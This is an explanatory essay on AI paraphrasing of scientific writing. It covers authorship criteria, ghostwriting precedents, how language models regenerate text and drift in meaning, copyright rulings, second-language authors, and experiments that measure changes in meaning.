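# AI Paraphrasing of Scientific Writing: Authorial Control and the Meaning of Authorship

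## What an author does, and what a model does when it rewrites a draft

In AI paraphrasing of scientific writing, a researcher uses a large language model to reword their own draft. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers paste a paragraph into a chatbot or an editing add-in and ask for anything from a spelling check to a full restatement. Proofreading corrects spelling, grammar and punctuation without choosing new wording. Polishing changes wording and sentence structure for clarity or fluency but aims to keep the content. Paraphrasing restates a whole passage in new words with the same intended meaning. Drafting turns notes or an outline into sentences the author had not written.

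Long before language models, scientists had working answers to how much of a paper someone else could write before the person on the byline stopped being its author. Those answers depend less on who wrote the sentences than a newcomer might expect.

### Authors, editors and ghosts

The best-known definition of a scientific author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). It dates to 1985, according to UKRIO's *Authorship in Research Publication 2-week Challenge*, a short course from the UK Research Integrity Office. The current wording, in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

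1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

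The second criterion can be met by either drafting the paper or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content, so a senior researcher who designed a trial and then criticised a colleague's draft in depth can qualify without having written a sentence of it. ICMJE says that writing assistance, technical editing, language editing and proofreading do not by themselves make anyone an author. It says authors should thank people who gave such help in the acknowledgments and specify what they did. The committee now also rules out listing chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy. The criteria fit some fields better than others. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* calls them "not always practical", partly because paid specialty writers now help to frame and analyse research as well as write it up.

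A byline also doesn't show who did what. The CRediT taxonomy, which became a US national standard with NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), divides the work on a paper into 14 roles, only two of which concern writing. "Writing – original draft" means preparing the first draft, "including substantive translation". "Writing – review & editing" covers critical review, commentary and revision, but only by members of the original research group. A translator who turns a whole manuscript into English therefore counts as a writer of the original draft, while a freelance language editor fits neither role. By that logic, producing a complete set of new sentences is writing, even if every idea in them is someone else's. Paraphrasing within one language does the same thing, but the taxonomy has no entry for it.

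In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009), a researcher, an editor and five medical writers debate paid help with manuscripts. The paper defines such help as ghostwriting when someone contributes substantially and nobody discloses it. The medical writers defended their work as long as the authors control the content and the paper names the writer and whoever paid. They argued that a ban would leave more research unpublished and would hurt authors who lack time or skill in English.

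Gøtzsche, the researcher, thought disclosure was too weak a remedy and wanted editors to insist that medical writers be authors. He argued that nobody can write a paper without judging and interpreting the data, so writers already meet the criteria for authorship. This argument hardly applies to a copyeditor who moves commas, but it is much harder to rebut for someone who turns tables of results into a discussion section, because choosing a sentence there often means choosing the claim. Kassirer, the editor, asked how much help with writing is acceptable but did not set a limit.

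Lawsuits over the hormone therapy Prempro later showed how far the help could go. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) draws on some 1,500 documents from litigation against the drug's maker, Wyeth. (Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs, though nobody paid for the article.) A communications firm, DesignWrite, wrote a first draft, revised it in response to Wyeth's comments, and only then showed it to the academic who was to sign the paper. DesignWrite assured one of these academics, "You have complete editorial control of the paper". She found factual errors and a slanted emphasis, and refused to be an author until the firm had made her many corrections. Others simply signed off. Fugh-Berman concluded that authors could generally revise as long as the marketing messages survived.

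Pfizer, which by then owned Wyeth, answered that the papers had passed rigorous peer review, and Thomas Stossel, a physician in Boston, objected that the analysis lumped legitimate medical writing together with ghostwriting (Scientific American, *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry*). Stossel's distinction is real, but neither reply changes the order in which people worked on the drafts. Peer reviewers judge the text and cannot see who decided its message. An acknowledgment may not help much either. The Senate Committee on Finance's *Minority Staff Report* (2010) found that papers could thank a writer for "editorial assistance" without disclosing the drug company's role.

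### How a model produces a "corrected" text

A copyeditor marks changes on the author's draft and leaves the rest as written, while a language model in a chat window writes a second text from beginning to end.

Software splits the request and the draft into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as one long sequence. The model computes a probability for every token that could start the reply. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the sequence. The model then computes the probabilities again with that token included, and this repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. The model therefore generates even an unchanged sentence afresh, and each word could have come out differently. The reply usually keeps the author's wording, because copying is very probable when the request is to correct a draft, but this is not guaranteed.

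A language model can plan ahead even though it produces text one word at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inside of a small model as it completed a rhyming couplet and found that it had chosen the rhyme word before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed that word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The experiment did not test editing, but if something similar happens there, a model may choose how a reworded sentence will end before writing its first word.

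Software companies' manuals describe how a model rewrites text. In one example from OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs*, a programmer wants to rename one item in a few lines of code, and the model regenerates the entire file to do it. The predicted outputs feature is meant to speed this up by letting the programmer supply the old file as a guess at the new one. Microsoft's *Predicted outputs* contrasts the same feature with having the model "regenerate all the text from scratch".

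A rule-based spelling checker, by contrast, looks each word up in a list and flags the ones that are missing, so it cannot turn "may suggest" into "suggests". Between spelling checkers and language models are correction systems that tag individual words as wrong and change only those. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) contrasts these with systems that generate the whole corrected text. It also offers a reason why language models overcorrect, meaning that they alter text that was already right. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token, and further training to follow instructions gives it more freedom, so its output drifts towards fluent prose and away from phrases that are correct but awkward. In a scientific paper, such a phrase may well be a hedge, a word such as "may" or "roughly" that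 limits the strength of a claim.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured the problem on essays by learners of English. When their plainest prompt told Gemini 3.1 Pro to fix grammatical and spelling errors and to copy any sentence that had none, only about 53% of its changes matched corrections by human annotators. The figure rose to 74% when they sent 15 sentences at a time with a much stricter prompt, which banned paraphrasing, listed 25 types of error and gave examples. A further-tuned prompt reached 82%, matching the best model trained specifically for the task. Instructions therefore matter a great deal, but in the preliminary tests, simply demanding minimal edits cut the share of real errors that the models fixed by 6 to 22 percentage points.

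Learner essays are not journal articles, and the 53% figure probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it was, because annotators miss errors. Staruch and colleagues estimated that at least 5% of the examples in a related set were wrongly annotated. But the same tendency appears in other kinds of text. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, reasoned that if a model corrects the same sentence several times, genuine corrections should recur while optional rewrites vary. They tested this on web text that contained few errors. Keeping only the edits that a small Llama model made in all eight attempts raised the share of edits that matched the annotators' from 20% to 38%, but lowered the share of real errors fixed from 62% to 33%. Because a model's edits vary between attempts, an author who submits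 the same paragraph twice should expect two somewhat different versions.

Most of these stray edits are harmless synonyms, but some change the meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report that even grammar-only requests significantly altered what essays meant. Damage can also build up over repeated passes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models carry out an editing task and then undo it, ten times over, on real documents from 52 professional fields. Perfect editing would have restored the original. Three of the strongest models of spring 2026 lost about 25% of the content on average, and giving models basic tools for reading and writing files or running code did not help. The tasks were demanding, such as splitting a ledger into separate files and merging it again, so the figure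 is weak evidence of how much damage one grammar pass does. Still, the losses are a reason to start each new round of editing from the author's own text instead of the model's last revision.

By showing each edit separately, a program can give authors back some of the control they lose when a model regenerates their text. In the tracked-changes mode of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, an add-in for Microsoft's word processor, each edit appears as a deletion and an insertion that the author accepts or rejects, much as with a human editor's marks. The author still has to judge whether a change in wording also changes the claim, since deleting "may" can strengthen a claim but is marked the same way as deleting a comma.

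### One finding, four requests

Suppose a researcher has written this about a small study:

> In our sample of 24 nurses, those who slept less than six hour made somewhat more errors on a memory test. This may suggests that short sleep affect recall, but the difference was small and we did not measured caffeine use.

The passage and the versions below were made up for illustration; no model produced them. Markings show how the polished and paraphrased versions differ from the proofread one, and how the drafted version differs from the notes.

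| Request | Result | Wording changed, claim kept | Claim changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | In our sample of 24 nurses, those who slept less than six hours made somewhat more errors on a memory test. This may suggest that short sleep affects recall, but the difference was small and we did not measure caffeine use. | "hour" → "hours"; "suggests" → "suggest"; "affect" → "affects"; "measured" → "measure" | None |
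| Polish | Among the 24 nurses in our sample, those who slept less than six hours made more errors on a memory test. This suggests that short sleep affects recall, although the difference was small and we did not measure caffeine use. | "In our sample of 24 nurses" → "Among the 24 nurses in our sample"; "but" → "although" | "somewhat" gone; "may suggest" → "suggests" |
| Paraphrase | Nurses who sleep less than six hours make more errors on memory tests. Short sleep thus impairs recall, though the effect was small and we did not control for caffeine use. | "but" → "though" | 24 nurses → nurses in general; past → present tense; "somewhat" gone; one test → memory tests; "This may suggest that" → "thus"; "affects" → "impairs"; "difference" → "effect"; "measure" → "control for" |
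| Draft from the notes "24 nurses, under 6 h sleep, more errors on memory test, small diff, no caffeine data" | Nurses who slept less than six hours made significantly more errors on a memory test than well-rested colleagues (n = 24), so hospitals should protect staff sleep. Caffeine use may partly explain this small difference. | Notes expanded into full sentences | "significantly" implies a statistical test; "well-rested" describes a group the notes do not; advice to hospitals added; missing data → possible explanation |

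Changes in the last column are meaning drift: the rewrite was supposed to preserve the claim but changed it or its strength. The paraphrase is deliberately bad, and a careful one could keep every qualification, but its faults are of a known kind. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) names three ways in which a summary can widen a finding: a statement about a stated quantity becomes one about a whole class, the past tense becomes the present, and a description becomes a recommendation. The first two appear in the paraphrase and the third in the draft. Such wording is not always wrong, as the same paper points out, and scientists use it themselves, but it is wrong here because the study had 24 nurses and found a small difference.

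"Control for" is probably the easiest error to miss. The researcher never measured caffeine, but a reader of the paraphrase could think that the data existed and nobody adjusted for them. Drafting from notes carries a different risk. The notes contained no "may" for the model to drop, so they left the strength of the claim open, and the author has no earlier sentence to compare with the result.

### Control over meaning, wording and approval

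Authorial control is the author's power to decide what a text claims, to choose how to word those claims, and to check and reject changes before publication. An author can keep one of these powers and lose another.

A chemist who writes in Portuguese and pays for an English translation gives up nearly all control over wording, but keeps control over meaning if able to read English well enough to question the translator. The academics who approved DesignWrite's drafts without insisting on a contribution of their own did little beyond approving them. The one who insisted on her corrections used her power of approval to regain control over the meaning, which she could do only because she knew the subject and checked the draft against what she knew. A doctoral student, by contrast, may write every word of a paper but lose the power of approval when a supervisor submits an altered version without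 asking.

The four ICMJE criteria do not protect these powers equally. One requires approval of the final version. Another requires accountability, which depends on some understanding of the meaning, since nobody can sensibly answer for a claim they did not know they were making. None requires control over the wording. A researcher who did the study, had a machine paraphrase every sentence of the manuscript, then reviewed the result critically and approved it could satisfy all four.

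The result then depends on how well the author reviews the new draft, and regeneration makes that review more work. A human copyeditor marks the changes, but a model returns a freshly generated page. Unless software lines up the two versions, the author has to compare every sentence, including the ones that needed no correction. People writing in a second language often have the most to gain from the help, but the difference between "may suggest" and "suggests" can be the hardest thing on the page for them to see.

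## Arguments about whose text it is after a machine has rewritten it

Suppose the researcher who studied the 24 nurses writes a full draft, has a model paraphrase every sentence, reads the result and submits it under her own name. Almost none of her original sentences remain, so the case resembles the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. The study and the order of the argument are still hers, but is she the author of the paper?

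Whose text it is depends on whether an author is the person who leads the research, answers for the paper, exercises judgement at every stage, or chooses the words. In most papers the same people did all of these things, so nobody had to decide which one made them authors. Ghostwriting separated these roles in some medical papers, and machine paraphrasing can now do so in any paper.

### Leading the research

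Kirov, Marinchev and colleagues (2026), in *From prohibition to integration*, take the view most favourable to the nurse researcher. They respond to the common complaint that a language model's text is derivative because the model learned from existing writing. Scientists, they argue, also spend years absorbing the language and methods of a field before they add anything to it, and if all scientific prose is derivative in this sense, new wording cannot be what makes someone an author. They base authorship on intellectual leadership, which they define as defining the problem, designing the study, interpreting the evidence and accepting responsibility for the conclusions. In their account, most of this happens before the writing, which is "only the final stage", and the manuscript records the inquiry without being part of it.

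By this standard she is plainly the author. She would probably still be the author if she had given the model notes instead of a draft, as long as the ideas were hers and she directed the writing critically. Kirov and colleagues require authors to verify every reference, factual claim and number, and to disclose any substantial use of a model. However good the prose, they do not consider it genuine scientific authorship if the core intellectual work was handed over to the model.

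But interpretation is part of that core work, and interpreting a result in a paper largely means choosing words for it. Whether short sleep "affects" recall or "impairs" it, and whether the nurses showed a "difference" or an "effect", are questions about the finding, and a researcher may not have settled them before she starts writing. Gøtzsche made much the same point about medical writers. He thought they could not write up a trial without judging its data.

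Research on writing offers some support. *The Psychology of Written Composition* (Bereiter and Scardamalia, 1987) describes two ways of composing a text. In "knowledge telling", writers put down what they already know about a topic, roughly as it comes to mind. In "knowledge transforming", they move back and forth between what to say and how to say it, so trouble with a sentence can lead them to change the idea. For example, a scientist halfway through writing a discussion section may discover that two results don't fit together. If much scientific reasoning happens this way, writing is more than the final stage of research.

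Kirov and colleagues' position holds up better against this objection for paraphrasing than for drafting. The nurse researcher wrote a complete draft before she opened the chatbot, so she had already done whatever thinking the writing required. Someone who hands over only notes may skip that thinking. The remaining difficulty is that the model chooses the words a second time. If it changes "may suggest" to "suggests", the paper contains an interpretation she never made, and having led the research won't help unless she reads the new sentences closely enough to notice.

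Kirov and colleagues accept that models produce unsupported claims, but they blame inadequate verification and point out that fraud and fabricated data are much older than chatbots. They want journals to share the work of checking by having submission systems use language models to examine references, factual claims, figures and internal consistency before peer review. Such a check might well catch a conclusion that goes beyond the results table. It would have more trouble with the paraphrase's statement that "we did not control for caffeine use". That statement contradicts nothing else in the paper, and only someone who knows that the study never measured caffeine can tell that it is misleading.

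### Answering for the paper

Readers rely on papers they cannot check for themselves, and when a paper turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain, correct or retract it. One can define an author as the person who takes on that duty. ICMJE's fourth criterion already includes this idea, and it is a major reason chatbots are not listed as authors. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues concluded that a language model could arguably meet two of the ICMJE criteria, by contributing to the design or analysis and by drafting the manuscript. A user could even get a model to "approve" the final version, though not in the sense that holds a researcher to account. The model could not be accountable for the work. If that is right, accountability still distinguishes the author from the tool even when the tool has written every sentence.

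The nurse researcher therefore qualifies again, and the number of sentences the model replaced makes no difference.

But the academics who signed off DesignWrite's drafts also had their names on the papers. Signing a text makes a person answerable for it without giving them any say in its contents. If the nurse researcher had submitted the paraphrase unread, she would be fully responsible for a text she had almost no control over. The journal would know whom to contact about an error, but readers would have no assurance that anyone had considered the claims before publication.

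A defender can answer that accountability begins before publication. People who will have to answer for a claim have a duty to check it, so an author who signs without reading has failed in that duty even if the paper contains no mistakes. ICMJE's rules fit this reading, since they require a critical contribution and final approval as well as a promise to be accountable. This is a good answer, but it makes the checking matter more than the signature, and a signature is weak evidence that any checking took place.

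Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that responsibility is also uneven, in that a language model's user may earn less credit for good text but keep full blame for bad text. They rely on an older distinction between blame and credit. A person can deserve blame for a harm they never intended if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit for something good only if they put in effort, showed some talent or made a sacrifice. A language model removes much of the effort and skill from writing without reducing the user's duty of care.

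If the nurse researcher's paper says that short sleep "impairs" recall and a hospital changes its shifts as a result, she can't blame the chatbot, because she should have checked the wording. But if a reviewer praises the paper's clarity, she deserves only part of the praise, and perhaps nobody deserves the rest. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call such cases "achievement gaps", good results for which no human can claim full credit.

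How much credit she loses depends on the kind of paper. Kirov and colleagues write that "science has never advanced because someone wrote better sentences." For an experimental report, where most of the credit goes to the finding, the loss is probably small. It would be larger for a review article or a theoretical essay, where much of the contribution is in explaining something well. She can also earn some of the credit back by comparing the two hundred paraphrased sentences with the originals, which takes effort and knowledge of the subject.

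Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore call for mandatory disclosure, both so that the people who vet a text know to take extra care and so that readers can judge how much credit is due. They want authors to submit their prompts and the model's output as an appendix, as they did for a brainstorming document they made with ChatGPT. But they exempt the use of a model to rephrase a small amount of text more succinctly, which would not cover a full paraphrase. The exemption makes sense for credit but less for vetting, because even deleting a single "may" can make a claim more certain.

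### Human judgement from start to finish

Branas and Levine (2026) argue in *AI and authorship* that final approval is not enough if machines have largely directed the process up to that point. They describe a scientific paper as a record of human judgement applied to evidence: what mattered, what to test, what to believe and what remained uncertain. On their view, people must therefore ask the questions, interpret the evidence and draw the conclusions themselves.

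Their concern goes beyond the honesty of any one paper. They argue that science corrects itself because many people pursue different questions in different ways, and that researchers' work will become less independent if they all rely on similar systems trained on similar data. Kirov and colleagues cite evidence that models' creative output is unusually uniform, but they don't think it matters much as long as humans keep the intellectual direction. For paraphrasing alone, Kirov and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, because groups that reword their papers with the same model have still run different studies. The worry would apply if paraphrasing pushed all their claims in the same direction, for instance towards stronger and more general statements.

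Branas and Levine divide uses of AI into assistance, which they allow, and delegation, which they don't. Assistance includes proofreading, editing and translation, but also literature reviews, data analysis and even hypothesis generation. Authors may not delegate the initial idea, the research objective, the final conclusions, the full account of a study's limitations or the "quality assessment of data or writing". The lists are not fully consistent, since a model may generate hypotheses but not the initial idea. Branas and Levine say that the line doesn't depend on whether a task is minor or difficult.

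Paraphrasing is on neither list. It is most like translation, which is allowed and also replaces every sentence, so the nurse researcher seems to be safe as long as she discloses what she did. But "Short sleep thus impairs recall", from the deliberately bad paraphrase above, is a new conclusion that she didn't ask for, and authors are supposed to formulate their conclusions themselves. Whether her request counts as assistance or delegation therefore depends on whether the paraphrase preserves her claim, which she can find out only by checking. The ban on having a machine assess the quality of writing raises a similar problem, because anyone who asks a chatbot to "improve" a draft lets it judge which sentences need improving.

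They also separate generative from nongenerative AI, and language editing causes more serious trouble for this distinction. They define generative AI as creating new content from patterns learned in training, and nongenerative AI as analysing existing material or performing constrained operations within predefined rules. In preparing a manuscript, nongenerative AI can resemble a spellchecker or a grammar checker. The comparison suits an older grammar checker with fixed rules, but a researcher who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar is using a generative model, even if the only error is a missing plural.

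This has odd results for disclosure, which Branas and Levine require whenever authors use generative AI to prepare a manuscript. A researcher who has a chatbot correct "six hour" to "six hours" must name the tool, its version where available, its provider, the date and the task. A colleague who gets the same correction from a rule-based checker apparently need not report anything, even though the two manuscripts could be identical.

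There is still a case for treating the two tools differently. Karpo and Chernodub's test showed that a generative model may reword sentences that had nothing wrong with them, which is a reason to watch generative tools more closely even on small jobs. It also means that "grammar checking" no longer describes a safe category of use. The important questions are how much the tool could have changed and whether the author checked the changes. An author who accepts or rejects each edit has exercised more of the judgement Branas and Levine want than one who pastes in a new page and reports the tool's version number.

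### Finding the words

Copyright covers a work's expression but not its ideas or facts, which anyone may use. Nobody owns the finding about nurses and sleep, then, but someone may own the sentences that report it. In a 1989 case about a commissioned sculpture, the US Supreme Court said that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Copyright law almost reverses the position of Kirov and colleagues, who regard the discoveries as essential and the wording as secondary.

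The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies these principles to generative AI. Using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright protection. If a system makes expressive choices, whether the result is protected needs further analysis and depends on how someone used the system, not on the kind of system it is. Branas and Levine's distinction between generative and nongenerative tools would therefore matter little to that analysis.

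The Office concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output, because they convey ideas and leave the system to determine the expression. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The resulting picture also included a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt had not mentioned. The Office compares repeatedly revising a prompt to re-rolling dice and considers the effort involved irrelevant. It also does not count choosing the best result as authorship, and quotes a comment by the law professor Daniel Gervais, who compared this to walking into a gallery with an idea in mind and finding a painting that fits.

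The scientific accounts of authorship give a lot of weight to reading and approving the final text, but approval alone does not establish copyright in the model's sentences.

The nurse researcher, however, supplied her own draft as well as a prompt, and the Office treats such "expressive inputs" differently. If a person's own work is perceptible in the output, that person is the author of at least that part. In the Office's main example, *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image generator a hand-drawn picture of a mask with stems and rosebuds and got back a photorealistic version. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still clearly perceptible, but not the realistic lips and rosebuds or the lighting. But it refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that software had redone in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The applicant had too little creative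 control over the result, and the photograph was not clearly perceptible in it.

Applying this to a scientific article takes some inference, because the Office's worked examples are mostly pictures and music. A proofread paper should be safe, since nearly all of the author's sentences are still there. The Office discusses an older case that supports this, *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, in which a man who had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps to his detailed instructions was their author, because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. Correcting plurals is close to what the printer did, but rewording every sentence isn't. After a full paraphrase, the perceptible human contribution may be only the selection of material, the order of the argument and any surviving phrases. Under the reasoning in *Rose Enigma*, the new sentences would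 probably fall outside the author's copyright.

The same report is more encouraging in its discussion of creators with disabilities, where the Office says that protection is available when authors use AI to "recast, transform, or adapt" their expression. It had registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech is limited after a stroke. Another singer performed the song, and a specially built model converted the performance into Travis's voice. According to the applicant, the conversion kept the other singer's phrasing and cadence. A good paraphrase also recasts an author's expression, but it does so by replacing the phrasing.

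Courts have since confirmed the general principle without ruling on a case like hers. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said a machine had made on its own. A federal appeals court held that copyright requires a work to be authored "in the first instance by a human being", a ruling discussed in the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, as reported in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). Because Thaler claimed no human contribution to the image, the outcome gives little guidance on text that a person wrote and a machine reworded.

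In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a more relevant case, Jason Allen argues that the image generator he used to produce a prizewinning image with more than 600 prompts is no different from a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* explains that the Copyright Office maintains he must limit his claim to his own original contributions. As of July 2026, Allen was still asking a federal court to overturn its refusal to register the image, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even if he loses, the nurse researcher has a stronger claim because she gave the system a finished text rather than instructions.

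Other countries may answer differently. The Copyright Office's report describes a 2023 decision in which the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image because the user's 150 or more prompts and later adjustments reflected his personal expression. It also describes a British statute that treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though it was unclear how the provision applies to generative AI.

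Scientists could fairly object that none of this settles whom to put on a byline. Suppose a ghostwriter writes an article about a trial that a physician designed and ran. If authorship lies in expression, the ghostwriter is the author and the physician is not, which is not what readers of medical journals want to know. Copyright would also allow someone to take another laboratory's idea and publish it in new sentences, which scientists would call plagiarism.

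A defender of the expression view can argue, more modestly, that wording matters to the person who produced it. The nurse researcher may have led the study, checked every claim and accepted responsibility for them all, and still find that the paper doesn't sound like her. Someone who thinks authorship is only leadership or accountability has no reason to call that a loss.

### Writers working in a second language

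Many scientists cannot confidently word a paper in English without help. Kirov and colleagues argue that language models make it easier for people who write in a second language to meet the expectations of international journals. They offer no data on this point, but non-native speakers do face extra difficulty when writing in English. Amano and colleagues, in *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science* (2023), surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries. Non-native speakers needed up to about 51% more time to write a paper in English. They were also about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report that a journal had rejected a paper because of its English, and about 12.5 times as likely to report a request to improve the language. These gaps are large, although they are based on researchers' own accounts, and a referee who complains about the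 English may have other reasons for disliking a paper.

AI editing arguably increases an author's control. Someone who can't tell how "suggests", "indicates" and "demonstrates" differ in strength already lacks some control over wording, and their first draft may claim more than they mean. A chatbot can offer several wordings for each sentence and explain the differences in the author's first language. The older alternatives were a patient colleague or a paid editor, and the editor might know English better than the subject. People also tend to understand more of a second language than they can produce, so an author may recognise the right sentence even if they couldn't have written it.

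However, recognising good English is easier than noticing that a fluent sentence has changed the draft's claim. Dropping "the" can help turn a finding about the nurses in one study into a claim about nurses in general, and a writer whose first language, like Russian or Japanese, has no articles could easily miss the difference. She may also trust the model's English more than her own and accept a change she would have questioned from a colleague.

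The two arguments are compatible because they concern different ways of using a model. An author who asks about one doubtful sentence, gets three versions and learns how they differ can choose among them. But if she has a model paraphrase the whole paper, she has several hundred new sentences to check in her weaker language. Translating the result back into her own language may reveal some of the changes, but it can also introduce errors, such as a hedge that the English version no longer contains. It is safer to have a colleague who is fluent in English and knows the field compare the main claims with the original draft.

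Porsdam Mann and colleagues' asymmetry also disadvantages second-language writers more. A native speaker who doesn't want readers to discount her prose can write it unaided, but a second-language writer who does so risks a complaint about her English. If the model strengthens a claim, both writers have to answer for it, but the native speaker has a better chance of catching the change.

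## Experiments on whether rewriting keeps the meaning

The more often a model changes a claim when asked to change only the wording, the more carefully the nurse researcher has to check its output. A quick read would be enough if this happened once in fifty papers, but if it happens in every other paragraph, she needs to compare the new text with her draft sentence by sentence.

Counting such changes requires a rule for when the meaning has changed. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) offers a usable one, which is that the meaning has changed if the source allows a situation that the rewrite rules out. If the source says a mineral holds "roughly 1.5 percent water", the true figure could be 1.49 percent, but a rewrite that says "exactly 1.5 percent" excludes it. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the true figure. Similarly, "may suggest that short sleep affects recall"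 allows for short sleep having no effect, and the rewrite "thus impairs recall" rules that out. Applying the rule with the two texts swapped finds claims that the rewrite has weakened.

Applying this rule to thousands of sentences would take a lot of careful reading, so most experimenters instead compute a distance between the two texts, count hedges, or ask another model to judge them. The choice of measure greatly affects the answer.

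### Measuring how far a text has moved

The essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 opinion pieces about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For each piece, the researchers had the student's first draft and the revision the student wrote after an expert commented on it. They gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five kinds of instruction: revise generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. They based the instructions on what people had asked a chatbot to do in a separate writing experiment with 100 participants.

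The first measure was embedding shift. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar content. Treating the numbers as coordinates makes each version of an essay a point, and the shift is the distance between the first draft and the revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. All three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, into a region that no student's essay had occupied.

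The second measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares vocabulary. Count how often each word *w* occurs in each version, turn the counts into proportions P and Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The divergence is 0 if both versions use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. If every word in a text occurs once and an editor replaces 30% of them with words not already in the text, the divergence is 0.3. Real texts repeat words, so their divergence doesn't convert directly into a percentage of words replaced. Word order doesn't affect the divergence, so it is 0 between "the drug beat the placebo" and "the placebo beat the drug".

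The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, where a higher score means a larger change. Claude Haiku, the model that altered the essays least, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5-mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. When asked for "minimal edits", the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. The models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students rarely changed their use of any word class by more than 5%.

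These figures are surprisingly high for minimal edits, and Claude Haiku's is higher than its figure for a general revision. The likely reason is that the "minimal" prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is a request for a paraphrase. The figures are therefore useful evidence about paraphrasing, but they are little help in predicting what happens when an author asks a model to leave good sentences alone.

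The grammar prompt is a better test of light editing. When the model didn't receive the expert's comments, the average shift was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5-mini. With the comments, the shifts were about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Even so, grammar edits moved the essays far less than paraphrasing did. Measured with a second embedding model, the "minimal" prompt moved them roughly five to nine times as far as the grammar prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that grammar edits significantly alter meaning comes from prompts that included the comments, and the evidence that a plain grammar request does so is much weaker.

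In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's version says that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", drops the "perhaps", and concludes that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. A word count would hardly detect the reversal, because apart from two synonyms it only changed the word order.

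The study tested three small, fast models on student opinion pieces, so its results may not apply to larger models or to scientific papers. The students' own revisions are also an imperfect baseline, since authors can change their argument between drafts but a copyeditor shouldn't. The bigger problem is that embeddings reflect style as well as content. Removing "I" and adding abstract nouns will shift an essay's embedding even if its argument stays the same, so part of the shift in a common direction may come from the models' shared style.

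The most reassuring result so far also comes from embeddings. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers reward style, using 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Half had been accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than those in the essay study, rewrote each paper in four ways: in English typical of native speakers, in English typical of non-native speakers, more confidently, and less confidently. The content had to stay the same for this test, so the prompts set out in detail what the model must not change.

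They then compared each rewrite with the original. The similarity of passage embeddings was between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. A comparison of words and two-word phrases, weighted toward distinctive terms, scored 0.992 to 0.998. AlignScore, a model trained to estimate whether the information in one text agrees with that in another, gave 0.895 to 0.982.

These scores support the nurse researcher's case less strongly than they appear to. In the less confident versions, hedges rose ninefold, from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words, yet the embedding similarity was still 0.998. A measure that barely responds to such a change cannot show whether a particular "may" survived. The averages also include many sentences that the model left unchanged, about 57% of the matched sentences in the native-style versions and 80% in the confident ones.

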